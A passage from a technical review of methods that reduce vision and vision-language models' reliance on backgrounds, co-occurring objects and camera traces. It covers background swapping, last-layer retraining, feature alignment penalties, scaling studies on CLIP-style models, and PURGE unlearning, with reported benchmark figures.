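| Rectangle around the bird | 82.5% | 78.9% |

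A rectangle around a duck usually contains some of the original water, which stays with the duck in every scene. Averaging therefore does not remove the water, and the anchor encodes it as part of the bird. A mask that cuts off the beak does less harm, because the rest of the bird is usually enough to recognise it.

For AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer found the opposite. Marking too many squares as bird reduced accuracy only slightly, while marking too few reduced it sharply. This is probably because AutoBackSwap reuses its training backgrounds. If the mask misses a duck's tail, the tail stays in the background, and the method may later paste a sparrow over that background and label the result "landbird". The network that fills the hole may also extend the tail into more of a duck. BAP avoids this because its new scenes come from a separate collection.

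AutoBackSwap therefore uses a strict threshold for cutting out the object and a generous one for clearing it from the background. How well the resulting hole is filled matters less. Filling it with the image's average colour instead of using the generative network lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

Marking objects by hand is impractical for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, produce several candidate masks for each image with segmentation software and let six pretrained classifiers choose between them. If p is the average probability that the classifiers give the correct class for the cut-out, q is the same probability for the filled background, and r is the object's size relative to the background, the score is

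log p + log(1 − q) + 2 log(1 − |r − 0.1|)

The score favours cut-outs that show the class and backgrounds that do not. However, the classifiers were trained on the original images, so they may rely partly on the usual background to recognise the class. Suppose a tight mask around a duck gives p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, while a mask that also includes some water gives p = 0.8, q = 0.05 and r = 0.25. The tight mask scores −0.73 and the looser one −0.60, so the method would choose the mask that includes water. These invented numbers show how a background bias could pass from the classifiers into the new training set.

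ForAug raised a ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to 75.5% when the only other image changes in training were basic ones, such as cropping and flipping. When training used a much stronger set of standard changes, accuracy was 81.9% with or without ForAug. Much of the first gain may therefore come from more varied training images in general rather than from changed backgrounds specifically.

### Traces of cutting and pasting

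Pasted objects rarely match their new scene exactly. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatches in lighting direction, shadows, colour tone, scale and perspective. Networks can exploit much subtler traces. In *Learning to Segment via Cut-and-Paste* (2018), a network used sampling artefacts in composites to "cheat" at its task.

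In BAP and AutoBackSwap, objects of every class have pasted edges, so the edges do not reveal the class, but they could still reveal where the object is. An encoder could learn to find the region with an unnatural outline and ignore everything else. This would work on Waterbirds, where the test birds also have pasted outlines, but fail on ordinary photographs. BAP's gains on CounterAnimal and NICO++ show that it does not rely entirely on such outlines, but not how much of its 92% on Waterbirds depends on them.

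A common remedy is to soften the edges. BAP slightly blurs the mask's edge, while ForAug blurs it by a random amount and can also mix untouched photographs into training. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) made several copies of each composite, each blended differently, so that the edges carried no consistent signal. This raised an object detector's average precision by 8 points over pasting without blending. Blending can also correct some differences in lighting and colour, but it does not correct implausible positions, such as a car on water.

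### When the background is not a nuisance

Zaazou and Thomas also tested the bird-trained CLIP encoder on scenes without birds, using zero-shot classification. Accuracy fell from 93% to 0% on classrooms, from 92% to 1% on canyons and from 81% to 1% on oceans. It fell less on scenes dominated by a single object, from 93% to 81% on igloos and from 97% to 70% on windmills.

As with SITH and Evidence Reset, someone therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a nuisance. Zaazou and Thomas suggest using the method for wildlife cameras, because an animal remains the same species when it moves to a new place. They advise against it where context gives an object its meaning. In their example, a red octagon is a stop sign only in a traffic scene.

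The mask also limits what the method can remove. A spurious feature on the object, such as hair colour in a photograph of a face, is copied with the object into every composite. A fire hydrant beside a car is removed with the background if the mask excludes it, but is kept as part of the car if the mask includes it. Neither BAP nor AutoBackSwap has results on UrbanCars, which would test this directly.

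BAP's effect is also easy to undo. When Zaazou and Thomas unfroze the trained encoder and fine-tuned it on correlated Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell sharply. They recommend keeping the encoder frozen and training only a new head for each task.

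## Whether the representation or only the classifier has changed

Training a new head on a frozen backbone can also correct a biased classifier, but it leaves every background feature in the representation, where later heads can use it. Worst-group accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the representation or only the classifier has changed.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the best-known repair of this kind, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

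1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Freeze the backbone and discard the head.
3. Fit a new linear head on a small held-out set in which every combination of class and spurious feature is equally common.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

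DFR works because the features can encode the bird well even when the original classifier relies mostly on the background. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained entirely on grey backgrounds.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. With the original heads, group DRO reached 90.6% on Waterbirds and ordinary training reached 68.8%. With retrained heads, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from its head, and the same was true of two methods that reweight classes or groups. The background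 also remained easy to recover from the features of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, where a linear classifier identified it with 91.4% worst-group accuracy.

However, Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, because a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a balanced head without training its backbone on any Waterbirds images.

Later work examined whether DFR needs balanced held-out data. Some researchers had found that retraining the head helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of both sets and found significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the first model did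 poorly on.

The features must also describe the object, an assumption that *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls tenuous. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found an exception, using images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, a retrained head could not identify the vehicle accurately. Researchers still develop repairs for frozen backbones. *HSFM* (2026), for instance, learns edits to the feature vectors that make a retrained head more accurate on difficult images.

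### Aligning features across backgrounds

Other methods train the backbone to give images of the same class similar features whatever their background. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) does this without background labels. It first trains an ordinary classifier and uses its predictions as a stand-in for the background. On Waterbirds, these predictions matched the true background in 94.7% of images. It then trains a second network to produce similar features for images of the same class with different predictions, and dissimilar features for images of different classes with the same prediction.

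Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that links this alignment to accuracy. For each class, with high probability,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C · D + sampling error

where B limits the size of the head's weights, C limits how fast the loss can change with the head's output, and D is the largest average distance between the features of two groups in the class. If the features of waterbirds on land and on water are close together, a head with small weights cannot treat them very differently.

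CNC reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.3% for a similar method that chose its pairs by class alone. CNC also lowered the estimated mutual information between features and background by more than 99%, although the distance D fell by only 13%. Most of the distance between two waterbirds probably comes from differences other than the background. On CelebA, the mutual information between features and gender fell by about 55%, which left much of the gender information in the features.

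Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use labels for the spurious feature and align only the group averages, or centroids. For C classes, d features and a spurious feature s that is 0 or 1, their penalty is

L = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d

where μ(c, s) is the average feature vector of class c with that value of s. Training minimises the classification loss plus λL, usually with λ = 20. In the made-up bird matrix, the two waterbirds differ by (10, 0, 1) and the two landbirds by (10, 0, −1). Each squared distance is 101, so L = 101/3, or about 33.7. Almost all of it comes from the scene and none from the bird, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty applies to both.

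As with LEACE, the background can still be recoverable in other ways when the averages are equal. The penalty also depends on scale, so dividing every feature by 10 divides L by 100 without removing any information.

The method computes a group's average within a batch only if the batch contains at least two images from that group. Otherwise, it uses a stored average from earlier batches, which may be out of date and through which no gradient passes. This is a practical problem for rare groups, because more than half of random batches of 128 Waterbirds images contain fewer than two waterbirds on land.

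### A fresh head on biased data

Izmailov and colleagues retrained heads on balanced data, which tests whether the features describe the object. Deng and colleagues instead trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, froze the backbones and fitted new heads to the original, biased training images, which tests whether a new head will learn the shortcut again. They also trained a linear probe to predict gender.

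The table gives results without and with the centroid penalty. The first two numeric columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows probe accuracy. Learning from Failure (LfF) and DebiAN use an additional network to find biases without labels for the spurious feature.

| Training method | Original head | Fresh biased head | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% → 54.6% | 40.0% → 44.6% | 93.2% → 80.0% |
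| LfF | 58.7% → 61.7% | 44.8% → 60.0% | 90.6% → 61.4% |
| DebiAN | 64.4% → 65.4% | 45.4% → 52.6% | 92.8% → 65.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% → 82.2% | 36.5% → 42.2% | 93.4% → 86.6% |
| DFR | 80.6% → 81.9% | 42.2% → 44.4% | 91.9% → 67.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% → 88.0% | 40.7% → 64.1% | 92.5% → 72.2% |

Group DRO's original head scored 86.3%, but a fresh head on the same backbone scored only 40.7%, about the same as after ordinary training. This supports Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO mainly improves the head. With the penalty, the fresh head reached 64.1%, so the backbone had changed in a useful way, though this was still 24 points below the original head's 88.0%.

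The penalty also lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%. The features still contain usable information about gender, because a probe that always predicted "woman" would score about 58%, the share of women in CelebA.

A lower probe score did not reliably predict a fresh head that was more accurate on the worst group. With the penalty, DFR's backbone had a lower probe score than group DRO's (67.5% against 72.2%), but its fresh head was about 20 points less accurate on that group.

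Some of the fresh heads' errors may be unrelated to gender. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a head trained on the original images may label uncertain cases "not blond" for both women and men. Comparing its accuracy on blond women and blond men would help separate this effect from the shortcut.

The protection mostly disappeared when the backbone could change. After 30 more epochs of ordinary training on the biased images, worst-group accuracy fell to 42.6% for group DRO and 44.4% for group DRO with the penalty. DFR with the penalty still reached 63.5%, but with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs. Anchor pre-training had a similar weakness when Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned its encoder on correlated images.

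### Results on backgrounds

Deng and colleagues tested newly trained heads only on CelebA. For backgrounds, the evidence is the accuracy of the original heads. On UrbanCars, they computed one penalty for the background and one for the co-occurring object and averaged the two, which requires labels for both. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 without and with the penalty.

| Training method | UrbanCars | Waterbirds |
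|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% → 82.7% | 79.0% → 83.2% |
| LfF | 67.7% → 85.6% | 79.4% → 86.5% |
| DebiAN | 63.7% → 79.6% | 80.1% → 87.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 56.7% → 60.1% | 80.8% → 80.9% |
| DFR | 78.1% → 83.9% | 91.3% → 91.4% |
| Group DRO | 74.1% → 87.5% | 88.8% → 89.9% |

The largest gain, 26 points, is over ordinary training, but part of it comes from labels that ordinary training does not use. DFR and group DRO are fairer baselines because they also use such labels. On Waterbirds, the penalty improved DFR by only 0.1 points and group DRO by only 1.1 points.

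Group DRO's gain on UrbanCars is harder to trust. The paper lists the same means and standard deviations for Group DRO's worst-group accuracy as for its accuracy on the training mix, so one pair of figures is probably a copying error. DFR's gain of 5.8 points does not have this problem.

The penalty acts only on the features it has labels for. Deng and colleagues added a watermark to half of the ImageNet training images and penalised the difference the watermark made. Accuracy on watermarked test images rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 76.0%. The background gap, which the penalty did not target, fell only from 6.5 to 6.0 points.

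### Why the variance penalty failed

Deng and colleagues also tried penalising the share of the features' total variance that lies along the gender direction. They calculated this direction by subtracting the average features of all women from those of all men. In CelebA, about 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so the direction also reflects hair colour. As with the pooled difference in the projection example, suppressing this direction can harm performance on the task.

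In a test with one random seed, this penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.6% to 38.3% for DFR and from 75.7% to 0.6% for Just Train Twice. With ordinary training, accuracy rose only slightly, from 38.3% to 39.5%. The centroid penalty raised accuracy for all three, to 81.1% for DFR, 78.8% for Just Train Twice and 61.1% for ordinary training. A third penalty, which pushes the gender direction to be perpendicular to the class direction, changed the results by less than 2 percentage points for four of the five methods tested.

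The exact size of these differences is uncertain. LfF with the centroid penalty scores 82.8% in this test but averages 61.7% in the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three seeds. The two sets of runs must therefore differ in more than their random seeds.

### Transfer to other tasks

Features trained to ignore gender for one task may be better or worse for another. Deng and colleagues froze the backbones trained on hair colour and fitted new heads to predict whether a person was smiling. The centroid penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for group DRO and from 74.2% to 76.9% for ordinary training. It lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 68.0% for Just Train Twice and from 72.9% to 69.5% for DebiAN. Accuracy for LfF and DFR changed by less than a point.

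Probes for other attributes show what else the penalty removed. With group DRO, accuracy fell by 20.6 points for lipstick and 15.3 for heavy makeup, both of which correlate strongly with gender. Correlation with gender does not explain all the losses. With DebiAN, accuracy on whether the mouth was open fell by 13.2 points, although this attribute's correlation with gender is only 0.10.

### What each test can show

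| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | The classifier works on every tested combination of class and background | Whether the features still encode the background |
| Probe accuracy | A probe of this type cannot easily recover the background | Whether another probe could, and whether the head uses it |
| Fresh biased head | A new head trained this way relies less on the shortcut | Other tasks, training procedures and fine-tuning |
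| Removing a direction | The current head does not depend on that direction | Whether the background also lies along other directions |

A representation can still contain an unwanted attribute when a probe for that attribute performs no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues analyse adversarial training, in which a network is trained both to perform its task and to make such a probe fail. In their example, the task is to predict a person's profession and the probe predicts gender. Two representations reduce the probe to 50% accuracy and still allow perfect prediction of profession. One of them mixes gender into the profession score, and training tends to select this one because it separates the professions by a wider margin.

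Removing a direction can instead make a head appear to use the background when it doesn't. In the earlier two-axis example with noise, removing the pooled background direction lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 97.7% to 55.9%, even for a head that uses only the object value x. Removing the within-class direction avoids this error.

The fresh-head test measures practical consequences more directly, but its result depends on how the head is fitted. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear heads tend to favour directions along which the features vary most. In the bird matrix, the scene values are ±5 and the bird values ±1.5. To change the score by 1, a head needs a weight of 0.2 on the scene or 0.67 on the bird, so a penalty on squared weights is about 11 times as large for the bird.

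Whitening rescales the features so that all directions have about the same variance, which removes the advantage of high-variance features. It raised the worst-group accuracy of a new head on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, without background labels or any change to the backbone. Poor accuracy with a new head can therefore reflect the strength of the background features as well as their presence. A fair comparison between backbones should report results with and without whitening.

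### When an encoded background matters

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that separates the contributions of the representation and the head. In their simplified model, the worst group's error is usually

Φ(½ab − ½cd)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The strength of the background difference in the features is b, and a measures how closely the head's weights align with it. The corresponding values for the object are d and c.

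Suppose that cd = 4, b = 4 and a = 0.5, so the error is Φ(−1), or about 16%. A new head with a = 0 lowers it to Φ(−2), or about 2%, and so does a new backbone with b = 0. The two repairs differ if someone later trains another head on biased data. With the original backbone, a can return to 0.5 and the error to 16%, but the new backbone has no background difference for the head to use.

Leaving the background encoded is mostly harmless when the head stays fixed and performs well on every combination of object and background it will meet. In that case, DFR takes less compute than changing the representation, and it preserves information that other tasks may need. The risk is greater when many users will share a backbone, because they may train heads on small datasets where object and background are correlated, with too few exceptions for them to notice the problem.

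Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that biases from pretraining can persist even after researchers adapt a model to a new task using a dataset from which they have removed the bias. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited biases, but corrected them with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of performance. To make these changes, the user must know which feature is spurious and have enough images in which it does not match the label.

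## Results on large pretrained models

Biases from pretraining can persist after a model is adapted to a new task, so it matters how much the most widely shared backbones rely on context. Many of these are vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images. Suppression can work on them. SITH's edits to OpenCLIP and anchor pre-training on SigLIP 2 both raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Such methods would be less necessary if larger models or training sets removed this reliance on context by themselves.

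### A comparison of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models from 16 families. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images. Each model classified images zero-shot on ImageNet, to measure general accuracy, and on CelebA and UrbanCars, to measure worst-group accuracy. CelebA has one spurious cue (gender), and UrbanCars has two (the scene and the co-occurring object).

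The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means two quantities rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
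| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy predicted robustness poorly when two spurious cues were present. On UrbanCars, three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

Large models are often trained on better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 25 of 26 pairs, the larger model was more accurate on ImageNet, and the average gain was 2.6 points. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 pairs, lower in 13 and the same in one, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

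The average loss in worst-group accuracy comes from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, so it does not show that size is harmful in general. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 48 points from the base to the large version in all five comparisons. The average change was −14.9 points over the nine SigLIP pairs but +1.5 over the other 17, which are CLIP models and a variant called CLIPA.

The co-occurring object also seems to be a bigger problem than the background. Sarridis and colleagues calculated the correlation between model size and accuracy for four kinds of UrbanCars images. It was 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the object was, and 0.16 when both were. Larger models thus tended to be more accurate almost as consistently when only the background was misleading as when both cues matched.

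Zero-shot results depend on how the researchers describe the classes. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 sentence templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report 87.2% on UrbanCars for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. This is higher than the best result among the 194 models Sarridis and colleagues tested, which include the same CLIP model, so the two studies must have set up the task differently.

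### Data, patch size and training objective

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that carefully selecting training data can add 25 points on UrbanCars. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the similarly sized CommonCrawl-2.5B, but the two groups of models probably also differ in architecture.

DataComp-1B is a filtered subset of the pool that also supplied the unfiltered CommonPool-1B. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but those trained on DataComp-1B were much more accurate on CelebA's worst group (81.1% against 52.7%) and on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%). Filtering therefore seems valuable, but its effect on how much models rely on scenes and neighbouring objects is uncertain.

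Smaller image patches helped more consistently. In seven comparisons that changed only the patch size, increasing patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered UrbanCars accuracy in six cases, and by 6.8 points on average. A larger patch is more likely to contain both car and background, which may make them harder to separate.

SigLIP models averaged 67.9% on UrbanCars, compared with 53.3% for CLIP models. The two groups of models differ in training data as well as training objective, and the study has no comparison that changes only the objective.

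### Animals on unusual backgrounds

UrbanCars consists of pasted images, so photographs are a useful check. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website for sharing observations of wildlife:

1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal and removed unclear ones by hand.
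2. They labelled the background of each photograph, for example as snow, water or grass.
3. They ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.
4. For each of these animals, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

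This selection exaggerates the drop in accuracy for the model used to choose the backgrounds, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. The table therefore gives the accuracy of other CLIP models, in percent.

| Backbone | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
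| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

Larger models and models trained on filtered data had smaller drops. Training on more data from the same kind of source made little difference. The drop for ViT-B/16 was 20.9 points with LAION-400M and 20.0 points with LAION-2B.

Part of the improvement with size comes from fewer errors overall. ViT-B/16's error rate was 1.7 times as high on the hard, unusual backgrounds as on the easy ones. For ViT-bigG/14, the largest model, the ratio was 1.9.

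*From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at separating real examples of a class from images that contained only something associated with it.

Networks trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP did. Some of this difference comes from how the test was designed, because the hard backgrounds are the ones on which a CLIP model failed. But Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that CLIP's objective gives no extra protection against spurious features, and their fine-tuning experiments with planted features supported this.

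### How much of the drop comes from the background

The hard photographs may be harder for reasons besides their backgrounds. To test this, Rubinstein and colleagues used segmentation software to cut out each animal, put it on a plain grey background and cropped the image around it. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the difference between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. The background therefore seems to account for a little under half of the difference. The rest must come from something else about the animals or the photographs, such as the animal's pose or how much of it is visible.

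The same procedure can correct for spurious backgrounds without any training. It divides an image into segments and classifies each one separately. Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the segment that shows the object. The first picks the segment for which the correct label has the highest probability, which requires knowing the correct label. The second picks the segment for which the predictions of five CLIP models are most confident.

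| Test, with CLIP ViT-L/14 | Whole image | Segment chosen with the label | Segment chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |

CLIP can therefore recognise most of these objects once the background is removed. In practice, the difficulty is finding the right object, and on ImageNet-9 mistakes in that step lowered accuracy more than the backgrounds had.

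### Objects without their usual neighbours

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, examined how models cope with unusual combinations of objects. They used photographs from MS-COCO and measured how strongly two types of object, i and j, go together:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of images that contain i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. This normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together. For example, two objects that each appear in 10% of images and appear together in 5% have an NPMI of 0.54.

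For each type of object, Gairola and colleagues compared photographs containing its most typical neighbours with photographs containing its least typical ones. Every model did better with typical neighbours, by 5.4 points for one object detector, 8.6 for a linear probe on DINOv3, 9.5 for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP. The models perform different tasks with different measures of accuracy, so these figures can't be used to rank them. When the researchers instead chose neighbours by co-occurrence in another dataset, the differences shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but remained in every model they rechecked.

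Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 images with up to five neighbours around an object, because photographs cannot show pairs that never occur together. For the DINOv3 probe, the difference between typical and atypical images was 10.8 points when only the background varied and 37.2 points with four neighbours.

Bad rendering does not seem to explain this. In an earlier version of the test, people named the main object in 98.3% of images without neighbours and in 97.3% of images with neighbours that never appear with it in MS-COCO. For a fine-tuned DINOv3, the figure fell from 98% to 67%.

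Gairola and colleagues also used the generated images to compare the effects of more training data and larger models.

| Change | Typical minus atypical, in points |
|---|---|
| More data: CLIP to OpenCLIP | 10.8 → 14.7 |
| More data: DINO to DINOv2 to DINOv3 | 19.3 → 21.5 → 23.9 |
| Larger model: OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | 16.5 → 11.0 |
| Larger model: DINOv3 ViT-S to ViT-H+ | 28.1 → 19.8 |

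This reverses the pattern on UrbanCars, where the amount of data predicted robustness and model size did not. The two studies use different measures, and more data can raise accuracy on unusual images, and so worst-group accuracy, while widening the gap between typical and unusual images. The comparisons also change more than one factor at a time. The three DINO generations use different training methods, and the larger OpenCLIP model has smaller patches. It remains unclear whether more data or larger models increase or reduce the reliance on context, but neither removed it.

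### Training with unlikely neighbours

To reduce this reliance, Gairola and colleagues paste extra objects into the training images and favour unlikely companions. If a is the largest object in an image, the probability of pasting an object of type j is proportional to

exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2)

A type that never appears with *a* is therefore about eight times as likely to be pasted as one with an NPMI of 0.2. A final training stage for fine-tuned models adds generated scenes with unusual combinations. The table shows the difference in points between typical and atypical images for DINOv3.

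| Training | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, ordinary images | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| Frozen backbone, random pasting | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| Frozen backbone, unlikely companions | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary images | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Fine-tuned, random pasting | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Fine-tuned, unlikely companions | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Pasting objects at random achieved most of the improvement. Much of the improvement was also possible with a frozen backbone, as in last-layer retraining, but fine-tuning the backbone produced a larger one.

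The near-perfect result on generated images did not carry over to photographs. On Objects365, a separate collection of photographs, fine-tuning with unlikely companions reduced the difference only from 7.9 to 7.7 points.

Removing neighbouring objects worked worse than adding them. Gairola and colleagues erased the second object from training photographs that contained two and filled the gap with generated background. The difference on generated test images fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and on photographs it rose from 4.8 to 5.2. A model that is often shown an object alone is still not trained to recognise it among unfamiliar things. This is a reason to prefer methods that vary the context over methods that delete it.

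### Camera and processing traces

Some nuisances cover the whole image, including the object, so masking the background would not remove them. For example, the lens settings, camera model, resizing method and amount of JPEG compression all leave faint traces in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) investigates why vision models encode these traces.

Their explanation is that the traces correlate with what the image shows. In LAION, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network can therefore use the traces as weak clues to the content.

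Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied the share of images that followed this assignment. As the share rose, a ResNet-50's features encoded the JPEG setting more strongly, and its accuracy on the original test images eventually fell. The features also encoded resizing and camera make more strongly, although the experiment had not linked either to the classes.

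The researchers found a similar effect in CLIP-style training on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs with different natural correlations between subject and camera settings. For each model, they tested whether other photographs from the same type of camera interfered with finding a photograph's closest match in content. The interference was greatest for the model trained on the strongest correlations.

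The training objective appears to matter. Self-supervised models such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or captions, were less sensitive to these traces than models trained with either. Their training also relies heavily on blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. When Stojnić and colleagues added all three to ordinary ImageNet training, sensitivity to both camera and processing traces fell sharply.

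For finished models, they add one linear layer after the frozen backbone and train it against a linear classifier that tries to identify the JPEG setting:

1. The classifier learns to predict the setting from the layer's output.
2. The layer learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. It also keeps each image's features close to the original ones and pushes apart the features of images with the same setting.
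3. The two steps repeat.

A linear layer can hide information from a linear classifier mainly by shrinking or removing directions, so this method resembles a learned version of the projections described earlier. The layer reduced sensitivity in models including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and kept or slightly improved their ImageNet accuracy. Training against JPEG settings alone also reduced sensitivity to other traces. On UrbanCars, by contrast, suppressing one cue increased reliance on the other. JPEG, resizing and camera traces probably share low-level features, unlike UrbanCars cues such as a scene and a fire hydrant.

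The layer often improved accuracy on ImageNet variants with corrupted images, artistic renderings or sketches. The most sensitive models improved the most, but DINOv2 sometimes became less accurate. But networks that encoded the traces more strongly were also better at detecting AI-generated images, so a general-purpose backbone may lose this ability if the traces are removed.

### PURGE: unlearning in models that answer in text

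Vision-language models that answer in text can infer an object from its surroundings, for instance by reporting a boat because the picture shows a harbour. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, which fine-tunes a model to stop giving such answers. It requires a retain set of answers to preserve and a forget set of answers to suppress. The paper describes three ways to build them:

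- PURGE-D splits each photograph with a mask. The object alone goes into the retain set and the background alone into the forget set.
- PURGE-H asks the model about original photographs and about copies without the object. Correct answers go into the retain set and mistakes into the forget set.
- PURGE-M uses a language model to suggest context cues and a detector to find them. Photographs with the object but not the cue go into the retain set, and photographs with the cue but not the object go into the forget set.

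In PURGE-M, the question might be "Is there a boat in the image?" and the answer to forget is "yes". The simplest loss is

−log P(retained answer) + λ log P(forgotten answer)

The second term has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the probability towards zero and damage the model. Negative preference optimisation, which usually worked best, replaces that term with

(2λ/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the current probability of the forgotten answer divided by its original probability, and β controls how quickly the pressure fades. At first r = 1, and this term pushes as hard as the simple one. With β = 1, the push is less than a fifth as strong once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

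Training changes small sets of weights added to the language model and, in two of the three models tested, the projector that passes image features to it. The vision encoder stays frozen, so PURGE changes how the model uses the image features but leaves the background encoded in them.

The main controlled test used images with the object missing but its usual context still present. The table shows how often the model reported the object anyway.

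| Test images | Base model | PURGE-D | PURGE-H | PURGE-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 61.2% | 12.3% | 18.1% | 21.4% |
| Object erased and filled in | 64.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Context cue without the object | 56.0% | 14.9% | 17.3% | 19.8% |

These test images come from the same three procedures as the training data, which favours the method. The paper also does not name the model behind these figures. A model could score well here just by answering "no" more often, but results on POPE, a separate set of questions about which objects are present, count against this explanation. There, PURGE-M raised the share of present objects that LLaVA-1.6-7B recognised from 54.5% to 96.2%.

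The paper also counts the new errors that PURGE-M introduced in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

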